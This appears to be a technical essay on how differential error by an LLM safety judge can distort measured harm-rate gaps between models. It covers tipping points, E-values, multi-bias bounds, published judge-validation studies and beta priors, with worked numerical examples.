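Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this kind of calculation in medicine in *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*. They matched 399,615 US patients with a recorded diagnosis of psychological stress to the same number without one, and followed both groups for eight skin diseases. They found no increased risk for most of the diseases. But some people in the comparison group were probably under severe stress that no doctor had recorded, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

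If stress multiplies the rate of a disease by h, and a share u of the comparison group has unrecorded stress, the observed ratio between the groups is

h / (1 + u × (h − 1))

If h is 1.30, for example, the observed ratio would be 1.21 with a quarter of the comparison group under unrecorded stress, and 1.13 with half. Curman and colleagues used their observed ratios to calculate the value of u that would conceal a true ratio of 1.30. It was 91% for atopic dermatitis, 97% for acne and 82% for lichen planus, all far above the 5% to 35% they treated as plausible. For hidradenitis suppurativa it was 29%, which is within that range, so their data are compatible with a true ratio of 1.30 for that disease.

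The observed ratios for the other four diseases were below 1. Unrecorded stress can pull a ratio towards 1 but not past it, so Curman and colleagues concluded that these results were incompatible with any raised risk. The tipping-point calculation was correct for unrecorded stress, but the conclusion is too strong because other errors were possible. Two common skin growths that the researchers did not expect stress to affect appeared 10% and 17% less often in the stressed patients' records than in the comparison group's. Doctors may have examined the stressed patients' skin less often and missed more disease, much as a judge with lower sensitivity on one model misses more of that model's harmful responses. When the researchers recalibrated their results using 22 outcomes with no expected link to stress, the intervals for all four diseases extended above 1, so the results no longer ruled out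 a raised risk.

### Objections to target adjustment

Lash and colleagues call this method target adjustment. They grant that it is easier to carry out and understand than other kinds of bias analysis, but they have three objections to it.

The method shows how bias could account for the whole distance between the observed result and the target, but it does not estimate the true gap. A developer who learns that f_A would have to be 4.1% still doesn't know whether the true gap is more likely to be 1 point or 4. This limitation matters little for checking whether the ranking of two models is secure, but it matters a great deal when someone must weigh the extra harm from model A against its benefits.

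Lash and colleagues also point out that the results are hard to evaluate when several biases are present, because many patterns of bias, plausible and implausible, could explain the same difference. The skin-disease study is an example. Even when judge error is the only bias under study in a comparison of language models, the judge has four error rates, and the grid above already contains 16 tipping points. If the experts' labels are also unreliable, there are even more possible explanations.

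Their last objection is that knowing which values would overturn a result can affect people's opinion of how plausible those values are. A developer who hopes to release model B as the safer product and learns that the tipping point is 4.1% may come to believe that 3.5% is the highest plausible rate. A competitor that makes model A may decide that 5% is quite likely. Neither has to be dishonest. For these reasons, Lash and colleagues would confine the method to cases with one source of bias, where the only question is whether plausible values could explain the distance to a particular target.

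Analysts can avoid the last problem by writing down the plausible ranges before they calculate any tipping point. Lash and colleagues recommend a protocol for every bias analysis, with a record of later changes and the reasons for them. For a judge, the protocol should give a range for each of the four error rates, the evidence for each range and the target that would change the decision. Greenland notes that the choice of range is somewhat arbitrary. A range that is too wide includes values that experts would recognise as absurd, and one that is too narrow leaves out real possibilities. Readers can at least challenge the choice if the protocol explains it.

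Experts may find it hard to give a range for an error rate directly. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints*, which studied how routine care and clinical trials differ in recording a cancer's progression. They had no validation sample, so they used clinical opinion on simpler quantities, assuming for example that routine care detects half of all progressions one to two months late. They then simulated 1,000 sets of patients to convert these assumptions into bias parameters.

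A developer could do something similar for f_A with simple arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of model A's harmless responses are long refusals that describe the danger in detail. Before seeing any tipping point, the team estimates that the judge wrongly flags between 5% and 10% of these refusals and 1% of the other harmless responses. The overall false-positive rate on A would then lie between

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 2.2%

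and

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 3.7%

If the other error rates stay at the values in the table of targets, the whole range is below 4.1%, so the team would not expect judge error to remove the gap entirely. But the range includes both 2.8% and 3.3%, so the team would need to label a sample of those refusals before it could rule out a true gap of less than 1 point or claim that the difference is statistically significant.

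## Can the tipping point be reduced to one number?

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) offers a simpler summary than a grid of tipping points. It reduces the four error rates to two ratios and proves that at least one ratio must reach a certain size for measurement error alone to explain an observed difference.

### The ratio bound

The two ratios are Se_A / Se_B, which compares the judge's sensitivity on the two models, and f_A / f_B, which compares its false-positive rates. If model A's true harm rate is at least as high as model B's, then

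true ratio ≥ observed ratio / (the larger of Se_A / Se_B and f_A / f_B)

where the true and observed ratios compare the models' true harm rates and flag rates. Setting the true ratio to 1 gives a corollary: judge error can explain away the whole difference only if at least one of the two error ratios is as large as the observed ratio. In the running example the observed ratio is 2.0. The judge would therefore have to catch at least twice as large a share of A's harmful responses as of B's, or wrongly flag at least twice as large a share of A's harmless ones.

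If the two models are equally harmful, the observed ratio is a weighted average of the two error ratios. The weights are the shares of B's flags that are correct and false. An average of two numbers cannot be larger than both, so the corollary follows.

The same method works for other targets. To bring the true ratio down to 1.5, one of the error ratios would have to be at least 2.0 / 1.5, or about 1.33. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio is about 1.5, so an error ratio of about 1.5 could be enough to bring that end down to 1.

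The sensitivity half of the condition is often easy to rule out. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so if the judge catches more than half of B's harmful responses, Se_A / Se_B must be below 2. The developer then only has to consider the false-positive rates.

### Comparison with the E-value

The example in VanderWeele and Li's paper concerns an error in measuring the exposure, not the outcome. In a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, women who reported low social support during pregnancy had higher odds of depression before the birth (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.22). The researchers asked about support at the same time as they assessed depression, so depression may have affected the answers. To explain the whole association, depression would have to change the odds of a given answer by a factor of at least 1.51 among women with the same actual support. A factor of 1.03 would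 be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to 1. This version of the bound uses odds ratios and needs extra conditions. A comparison of language models can use the simpler version, because the developer knows which model wrote each response.

Medical researchers more often report the E-value, a similar number for unmeasured third factors such as the gene in the smoking debate. It is the strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that the factor would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an observed ratio R:

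E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

An observed ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, but differential judge error of 1.1 could explain it. In the running example, the E-value is 3.4, and differential error of 2.0 could explain the result. The E-value is higher because a third factor creates a false association only through its links with both the exposure and the outcome, while judge error changes the flags directly. Reporting an E-value for judge error would therefore make the comparison look more robust than it is.

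VanderWeele and Li suggest that large differential errors may be less common than unmeasured third factors, partly because some outcomes, such as death, are objective. A judge's opinion that a response is harmful is not objective in that way.

Researchers often report an E-value for the estimate but omit the less flattering one for the confidence interval. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* notes that 33 of 87 articles in one review did this, and recommends reporting both as standard practice. A developer should likewise report both the 2.0 for the estimate and the 1.5 for the confidence interval.

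### Adding other sources of bias

Judge error may not be the only problem in a comparison. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, show that an analyst can multiply the worst-case factors for misclassification, selection and unmeasured third factors to limit their combined effect on a ratio. For a misclassified outcome, the first factor is the larger of the two error ratios. For a third factor that is a times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by b, the worst case is

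a × b / (a + b − 1)

Smith and colleagues applied the method to a study in which children whose mothers took vitamins during pregnancy had about half the risk of leukaemia (ratio 0.51, interval 0.30 to 0.89). Mothers of sick children may have been more likely to forget or deny taking vitamins, and the researchers allowed a factor of 1.59 for this. They also assumed that a healthy habit was twice as common among vitamin takers and that lacking it raised the risk by a factor of 1.22, which contributes another factor of 1.10. Together these biases could have distorted the result by a factor of 1.75. Correcting for them moves the ratio to 0.89 (interval 0.52 to 1.56), so the apparent protection could be mostly error.

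In a model comparison, the developer might discard responses that exceed a length limit, and estimate that this inflates the ratio by a factor of at most 1.2. If neither of the judge's error ratios is above 1.5, the combined factor is at most 1.8. With an observed ratio of 2.0, the true ratio is then at least 2.0 / 1.8, or about 1.1. The two problems together could account for most of the difference, even though neither looks serious alone.

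The multi-bias E-value is a single number, the strength that every bias parameter would need to explain the observed ratio if all the parameters were equal. When all three kinds of bias are present, there are seven parameters, and each would need a strength of only 1.89 to explain a ratio of 4, or about 1.46 to explain a ratio of 2. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters are unlikely to be equal, and suggest using the number mainly to plan studies and decide where a fuller analysis is worthwhile. The free R package EValue calculates both the number and the bounds.

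### A ratio of two may not be enough

The corollary gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on both models, and its false-positive rate is 1% on B and 2% on A. The false-positive ratio is 2, so the condition holds, but A's corrected rate is

(0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 5.1%

which is still about twice B's 2.5%. With these error rates for B, only about a third of its flags are false. If the models were equally harmful, doubling the false-positive rate would therefore raise the observed ratio to only about 1.3. An observed ratio of 2.0 would require a false-positive ratio of 4.1.

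If both error ratios are 2, the two models' true harm rates are equal. For example, both rates are 5.1% if sensitivity is 0.80 on A and 0.40 on B, and the false-positive rate is 2% on A and 1% on B.

Bounds of this kind can be far from the actual bias. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the E-value on records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, comparing users of certain painkillers with non-users. After adjustment for 14 other characteristics, the ratio for a later psychiatric diagnosis was 1.15, which they treated as the truth. Without adjustment it was 1.24, a bias of 7%, with an E-value of 1.79. Yet the strengths of the omitted characteristics, on the E-value's scale, were about 10 and 261. A reader who compared those strengths with 1.79 would have concluded that the association could easily be false. The corresponding bound allowed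 a true ratio as low as 0.13.

Sjölander and Greenland conclude that an E-value can cause false optimism when it is large and false pessimism when it is small. One reason is that it only restates the observed ratio and contains no information about the likely bias. The 2.0 in the running example has the same limitation, because it comes entirely from the 120 and 60 flags and would be the same whether the judge was careful or careless.

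### The same bound for differences

A similar bound applies to the harm gap. A false gap is a weighted average of the sensitivity difference and the false-positive difference, so for the whole observed gap to be false, at least one of these differences must be as large as the gap, which is 3 percentage points in the running example. For the confidence interval to reach zero, one of them would have to be at least about 1.7 points.

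*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives a decomposition that also covers models whose true rates differ. For harm rates, with π_A as A's true rate, it becomes

observed gap = (Se_B − f_B) × true gap + (Se_A − Se_B) × π_A + (f_A − f_B) × (1 − π_A)

The first term is the true gap, shrunk by shared error. The other two terms are the distortion from differential error, and their sum cannot exceed the larger of the two differences. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* derives the same split for successive versions of an agent. When two versions are close in quality, the true gap is small, so differential error makes up most of the mistake in the comparison.

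In the example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a judge labels responses as good or not good, so its sensitivity is the share of good responses it labels correctly. On the old version, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. The new version raises the true share of good responses by 2.0 points, to 65%. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the measured improvement would be 1.7 points. But if its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version, it mislabels additional good responses equal to 1.95% of all responses, and the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points.

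If a team knew only that neither error rate differed by more than 3 points, it could conclude very little from this result, because the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

### Which scale suits rare harms?

A 3-point fall in sensitivity has a large effect in that example because 65% of the responses are good. When harm is rare, differences in sensitivity have little effect on the gap, so the difference bound is almost useless for them.

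For false-positive rates, differences work much better than ratios. The table shows what it would take to remove the gap in the running example if the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on both models:

| f_B | False-positive ratio needed | Difference needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 3.1 |
| 0.5% | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The difference bound of 3 points is close to the true requirement in every row, but the ratio bound of 2.0 is exact only in the last row.

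A large ratio of tiny false-positive rates can therefore have little effect on the corrected gap. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of A's harmless responses and 0.01% of B's, the ratio is 10, five times the bound. But in 2,000 responses from each model, the judge would make about two false flags for A and probably none for B, lowering the corrected gap by only about 0.1 points.

Ratios of small rates are also hard to estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* measured how often an automatic scorer wrongly reported an unsupported claim under six kinds of prompt, using another language model's labels as the reference. The lowest rate was 1 in 38 and the highest was 7 in 21, a ratio of almost 13. One more false positive among the 38 would have halved that ratio. An overall test found no significant difference between the six rates.

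Suppose experts label 600 harmless responses from each model in the running example and find that the judge wrongly flagged 12 of A's and 6 of B's. The ratio of the false-positive rates is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.3, which includes the 4.1 that would remove the gap. The difference between the rates is 1 percentage point, with an interval from about −0.4 to 2.6, which excludes the 3 points that would remove it. The labels are therefore enough to show that false positives alone do not explain the gap when we use the difference, but not when we use the ratio.

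For sensitivity, the ratio is the better scale. If the judge makes no false flags, a sensitivity ratio of exactly 2.0 removes the gap, whatever the two sensitivities are. The best short summary for rare harms therefore uses a ratio for sensitivity and a difference for false positives. If the judge's sensitivity on A is k times its sensitivity on B, and k is between 1 and 2, removing the gap requires

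f_A − f_B ≥ A's flag rate − k × B's flag rate

If the judge catches 80% of A's harmful responses and 60% of B's, k is 1.33, and the false-positive rates must differ by at least 6 − 1.33 × 3, or 2 points, for judge error to explain the whole gap. The gap is easiest to explain this way if all 60 of B's flags are correct. B would then have produced 100 harmful responses. If A produced the same number, the judge would have correctly flagged 80 of them, and the other 40 of A's 120 flags would have to be false.

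## Do judges' error rates differ between models by that much?

Judge error would explain the whole gap in the running example if the judge's false-positive rate were about 3 points higher on model A than on model B. A smaller difference would be enough if the judge also caught a larger share of A's harmful responses than of B's. Published measurements make differences of this size plausible, but no study has yet measured one precisely for two current models answering ordinary requests.

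One reason is the cost of expert labels. A developer would need them for about 400 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 4.1%. Most validation studies label a few hundred responses in total and report a single pooled error rate, which cannot show a difference between models.

### When are two harm rates comparable?

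*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. The paper treats each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability.

The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Two-year survival under a new drug, for example, shouldn't be compared with three-year survival under an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods. The reported rate of 0.89 counted a success if any of 392 responses to a prompt was harmful, while the rate of 0.31 was based on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.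 Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would count a prompt as a success 98% of the time even if all 392 responses were harmless.

The other condition, measurement validity, requires the reported rates to reflect what the researchers meant to measure. A test can fail this condition before any judge is involved. In one set of supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only 1 of the 10 prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of the provider's policy if a model complied.

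A test can also fail because the judge's error rates differ between systems. In the paper's constructed example, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags the first at a rate of 60% and the second at 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

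As evidence that judges' error rates differ between models in practice, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but seldom made that mistake on other models. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and note that studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) rarely do so.

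### Human labels, split by model

The most relevant measurement comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well models resist jailbreaks that seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. An automated judge scores each response on compliance, relevance and harmful content, and flags it only if all three scores are high enough. To check the judge, team members labelled 600 responses, about 200 each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers had experience testing models but were not experts in the weapons concerned.

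The judge's pooled false-positive rate was 2.3%, with 4.6% on Gemini and below 3.0% on each of the other three models. Gemini's rate was therefore between 1.6 and 4.6 points higher than theirs, a range that includes the 3.1 points needed in the running example. The other three models differed from one another by less than 3 points. Sensitivity was similar on the two models with published figures, at 75.3% on Gemini and 77.0% on Grok.

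Timm and colleagues conclude that judge error does not affect their relative comparisons. That conclusion is reasonable for their leaderboard, where the differences between models are very large, but it would not be safe for two models with flag rates of 6% and 3%. The leaderboard also includes newer models, from three of the four developers, that the check did not cover.

The 4.6% is uncertain, partly because it probably represents only three to five false flags, as about half of Gemini's 200 responses were harmless. The sampling also differed between models. For Gemini and Grok, the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which raises the measured false-positive rate if the judge normally flags fewer than half. They sampled Claude's and GPT's responses at random, so Grok is the fairer comparison for Gemini. They also re-examined only the human labels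 that conflicted with the judge's verdict, which can correct human mistakes that made the judge look wrong but can't find cases where both were wrong.

The judge's error rates varied more between subjects than between models. Its false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3.0% in other subjects. It missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Its error rates could therefore differ considerably between two models that fail in different subjects.

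*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found larger differences with less accurate judges. It compared four safety judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier (a judge based on Llama 2) correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

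Accuracy on such a balanced sample equals (1 + Se − f) / 2, so Se − f was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. The judge therefore flagged Llama's harmless responses more often than its harmful ones. Since Se − f differed by 0.26 between the models, at least one of sensitivity and the false-positive rate must have differed by 13 points or more. Fiedler also found that judges' accuracy varied between models, with especially low specificity for Gemma 3 on biology questions.

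The judges' accuracy varied with the content as well as the model. The four judges averaged below 60% accuracy across the study's 100 harmful behaviours, but 70% on the 41 easiest to judge.

These figures cannot be applied directly to an ordinary comparison. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so the 5,205 that people considered harmless were unusually difficult cases. The balanced data also had only about 140 responses for each combination of model and prompting method. With samples of that size, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference in accuracy runs from about 1 to 25 points, and the paper singled out this pair as an example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is good evidence that judge accuracy can depend on the model, but weak evidence about the usual size of the difference.

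### Two judges on the same responses

A cheaper check is to have another judge label the same responses. This shows where the judges disagree, but not which one is wrong.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used this check on answers to medical questions. A response counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment plan on insufficient evidence. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 3,534 responses from four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and agreed on 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano alone labelled 1,147 responses unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone labelled 15.

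The judges' disagreement varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano rated 54 percentage points more of Gemini's answers unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but only 4.7 points more of Grok's. Replacing GPT-5.4-nano with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would therefore change the measured harm gap between Gemini and Grok by about 49 points. In one part of the study, a prompt intended to make answers safer appeared to make Gemini's less safe when GPT-5.4-nano judged them and safer when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

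To find out which judge was more accurate, Afrasyab asked physicians to rate some responses without knowing the model or the judges' verdicts. In a set of 66 usable responses, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6 that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 27 of the other 60. Another set included many responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged. Two physicians considered all 46 usable ones safe, as Claude Sonnet 5 had. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings of that set as unreliable.

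Afrasyab does not split the physicians' results by model. If the physicians' view of the disputed responses also holds for Gemini's disputed responses, GPT-5.4-nano's false-positive rate on Gemini was above 50%. Its rate on Grok was probably no more than about 9%, because it flagged only about 9% of all Grok's responses in the main comparison. The false-positive rates would then differ by more than 40 percentage points.

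A difference that large is impossible in the running example, where the flag rates limit the false-positive rate to about 6% on A and 3% on B. The clinical study shows what can happen with an inaccurate judge and a subjective definition of harm, but it is poor evidence about judges that rarely flag harmless responses.

Checking only the flagged responses can hide a difference between models. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a model before and after safety training, using Llama Guard as the main judge and a DeepSeek-based judge as a check. For 252 of 400 requests, Llama Guard labelled the original model's response unsafe and the trained model's safe. The DeepSeek-based judge confirmed about 58% to 60% of those 252 flags and 58% of Llama Guard's flags on the trained model, so Llama Guard might seem equally reliable for both models.

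If the DeepSeek-based judge's labels are treated as correct, Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 7% on the trained model (26 of 351 harmless responses) and at least 40% on the original model (at least 100 of at most about 250). Both rates measure disagreement between the judges, since people did not label the full set.

### Effects of style and content

One cause of differential error is writing style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested style separately from content. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed what people considered harmful.

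When the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard's miss rate hardly changed, but its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points had little effect on any of the four judges' miss rates. The sample was small enough that each response changed a rate by 2 percentage points, so LLaMA Guard had only three extra false positives. The judges Eiras and colleagues tested are also old now, and the size of the effect may have changed. The experiment still shows that a judge's error rates could differ between two models even if the models conveyed the same content.

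Models respond differently to the same requests. In the Chinese benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?*, 53% of Qwen3.5's responses contained typical refusal wording, compared with 12% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. A judge that classifies refusals more accurately than other harmless responses would therefore have different false-positive rates on the two models.

The benchmark tested seven judges as well as four models. On disguised or reworded queries, the judges caught between 23% and 64% of unsafe responses. Six wrongly flagged between 3% and 15% of safe responses, and the seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69%. No judge caught more than 27% of the unsafe responses that hid harmful content in the first letters of their lines.

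On ordinary queries, between 0.93% and 3.35% of each model's responses were unsafe, so false flags could easily outnumber correct ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* does not report judges' error rates separately for each model, but anyone could calculate them from its public records, which contain the model's name, the reference label and all seven verdicts for each of 37,660 responses. Other language models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked a sample.

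The prompt given to a model can also change the scorer's errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* had six models answer the same questions about invented people, places and films under several prompts. One prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points when measured with the scorer but by 2.3 points when measured with the reference labels, so scoring error added 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The study compares prompts instead of models, and its reference labels came from another language model.

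### Studies that find few errors or little change

Scoring error does not always change a comparison much. In the same study of prompts, another difference was −16.3 points with the automatic scorer and −16.7 with the reference labels.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which examines the effects of rewarding models for misbehaviour during training, also found that its comparisons between models came out the same with a second judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge of harmful answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash re-judged a sample of 300 requests. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Similar checks on three other measures gave kappas from 0.88 to 0.99.

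This is reassuring, because if one judge's error rates had differed greatly between models, some comparisons would probably have changed. It does not rule out errors that both judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, has stronger reference labels. Two people labelled 185 responses without knowing which model produced them, and agreed on 182 of the 183 that both classified as safe or unsafe. One judge made six false positives against the final human labels and the other made seven, and each missed one unsafe response. The published agreement statistics imply that about 170 responses were harmless, so the false-positive rates were roughly 3.5% and 4.1%.

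These low overall rates are compatible with a difference of 3 points between models. The sample contained only five or six responses from each of 36 combinations of model and test configuration, and the paper does not report which models' responses were falsely flagged. If most of the false flags were on one model's responses, that model's false-flag rate could easily be 3 points above another's.

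*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* offers better evidence against a large difference in false positives, because its judge wrongly flagged only 1 of 88 harmless responses. The paper argues that the judge's 13 misses shrink the measured gap between training methods, which would make its reported improvements conservative. This assumes the judge misses a similar share of harmful responses for each method, but the paper doesn't report those shares separately.

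Its sample also contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which makes the judge look more sensitive than it would be on models with fewer flags. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's responses and, as in the sample, is wrong about 1% of flagged responses and 13% of unflagged ones. Its sensitivity would then be about 46% instead of 88%, and its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%. False positives would matter even less, but sensitivity could differ much more between models.

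Disagreement between human annotators limits how precisely any of these studies can measure judge error. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found harm rates close to those in the running example, such as 1.5% and 3.1% for two Qwen models. In a check of 1,050 prompts and responses, one annotator marked 161 as harmful, the other marked 103 and the judge marked 163.

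The two annotators agreed on 92.57% of cases, so the one who marked 161 cases as harmful was alone in doing so for 68 of them. If the other annotator's labels are treated as correct, this annotator has a false-positive rate of 7.2%, more than twice the difference that would remove the gap in the example. The choice of annotator could therefore determine whether a study finds a 3-point difference between models.

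### How far-fetched is a 3-point difference?

A developer cannot rule out a 3-point difference in false-positive rates between models on this evidence. The most relevant studies are those whose judges seldom flag harmless responses, because a judge with a high false-positive rate could not have produced B's flag rate of 3%. Of these, only Timm and colleagues report false-positive rates by model, and the rate for Gemini's responses may have been 3 points higher than for another model's. The rates for the other three models in that study were closer together, so there is no good evidence that such differences are typical.

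The table gives the differences that the studies report or imply, in percentage points. It leaves out studies that give only pooled error rates.

| Study and comparison | Setting | Reference | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues: Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models | Adversarial | Human labels | 1.7 (Grok 4.3 only) | Between 1.6 and 4.6 |
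| Timm and colleagues: any two of Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Adversarial | Human labels | Not given | Less than 3.0 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*: Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-27B | Direct harmful requests; only responses already flagged by another judge | Human labels | At least 13 in one of the two rates | At least 13 in one of the two rates |
| Afrasyab: Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 | Ordinary medical questions | Another judge, with a partial check by physicians | Not given | More than 40, if the physicians' view holds for Gemini |
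| *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*: one model before and after safety training | Adversarial benchmark | Another judge | Not given | At least 33 |
| Eiras and colleagues: the same responses before and after rewriting as stories | Adversarial benchmark, ordinary change of style | Human labels | From a fall of 24 to a rise of 2, depending on the judge | From a fall of 8 to a rise of 6, depending on the judge |
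| *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*: six prompts, pooled over six models | Ordinary factual questions | Another language model | Up to 30, from very few cases | Up to 31, not statistically significant |

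## How should priors on the differences be set?

A tipping point shows how large a difference in judge error would explain the gap, but not how likely that difference is. To estimate how likely it is, the analyst needs a prior for each of the judge's four error rates. The most important feature of these priors is the difference in error they imply between the models, because error that both models share cannot create a gap.

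There is no settled method for setting these priors. Greenland (2021) calls for better ways to judge them in *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis*, and regards the resulting intervals as example analyses that rest on questionable assumptions.

### Sources of evidence, strongest first

The best evidence is a validation sample from the two models being compared. Lash and colleagues recommend devoting a substantial share of a study's resources to internal validation, even if the main study has to be smaller. A developer loses little by doing this, because extra unlabelled responses only reduce sampling error.

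The usual methods for internal validation assume that the validation data are unbiased. But experts can mislabel responses, and the responses they label may not be a random sample. For example, if reviewers skip long responses and the judge makes most of its mistakes on model A's long refusals, the sample won't reveal the differential error it was meant to detect.

A random sample also provides much more information about false positives than about sensitivity. At a true harm rate of 2.5%, 100 labelled responses contain two or three harmful ones on average. Finding 50 would take about 2,000 labels per model, as many as there are responses in the running example. An analyst may therefore have good evidence for the false-positive rates but have to rely on weaker sources for sensitivity.

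The next best source is validation of the same judge on other models. Lash and colleagues point out that such data have their own systematic and random errors but can still help to set a range. Greenland adds that a 95% confidence interval from another study is too narrow to serve as a 95% prior interval, because it leaves out uncertainty about whether the result applies to the new study.

In *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, Johnson, Flanders and colleagues show how error rates borrowed from other studies can mislead. They had self-reported and measured heights and weights for 8,123 American women, so they knew that the true odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06, while self-reports gave 5.53. They then acted as if they had no measurements and took error rates from five published validation studies, none of which gave separate rates for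 women with diabetes. Under four assumptions about how error rates might differ between women with and without diabetes, the corrected odds ratios ranged from 6.39 to 9.37. Three of the four were further from 6.06 than the uncorrected 5.53 was. Most validation studies of judges have the same limitation, since they report one pooled error rate for all models.

Expert opinion comes last. Lash and colleagues doubt that asking experts directly will reliably produce accurate values. Experts read selectively, overrate their own studies, understate their uncertainty and may prefer one answer. A representative sample of them is also hard to obtain. Lash and colleagues therefore advise analysts to read the literature themselves instead of relying on opinion alone. These problems are acute for a judge, because the people who know it best often built it.

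### From labels to a prior

Suppose experts identify 100 harmless responses from each model, and the judge has wrongly flagged 2 of A's and 1 of B's. A convenient way to express belief about a rate is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Starting from there, each false positive adds 1 to a, and each harmless response that the judge passed adds 1 to b:

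Model A: Beta(1 + 2, 1 + 98) = Beta(3, 99), with a mean of 2.9%

Model B: Beta(1 + 1, 1 + 99) = Beta(2, 100), with a mean of 2.0%

*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* similarly based its beta priors on two-by-two tables comparing reported diets with reference diets.

The difference between the two false-positive rates has a mean of 1.0 percentage point and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A difference of 3.1 points would remove the gap in the running example. That is about one standard deviation above the mean, so a normal approximation gives about a 16% chance of a larger difference. An exact calculation gives about 15%.

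Now suppose the experts label 1,000 harmless responses from each model and find the same error rates as before, with 20 false positives for A and 10 for B. The distributions become Beta(21, 981) and Beta(11, 991). The mean difference is still 1.0 point, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.56 points, and the same approximation gives a chance of about 0.01% that the difference exceeds 3.1 points.

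### From a range to a prior

When there are no labels, an expert can give a range for the error rate and the probability that the rate falls inside it. Lash and colleagues convert this into a prior with the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A normal distribution on the logit scale corresponds to rates between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a judge's false-positive rate lies between 5% and 20%. The logits of these limits are −2.94 and −1.39. Their midpoint, −2.17, corresponds to a median rate of about 10%. The distance between them is 1.56, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations. The standard deviation is therefore 1.56 / 3.92, or 0.40.

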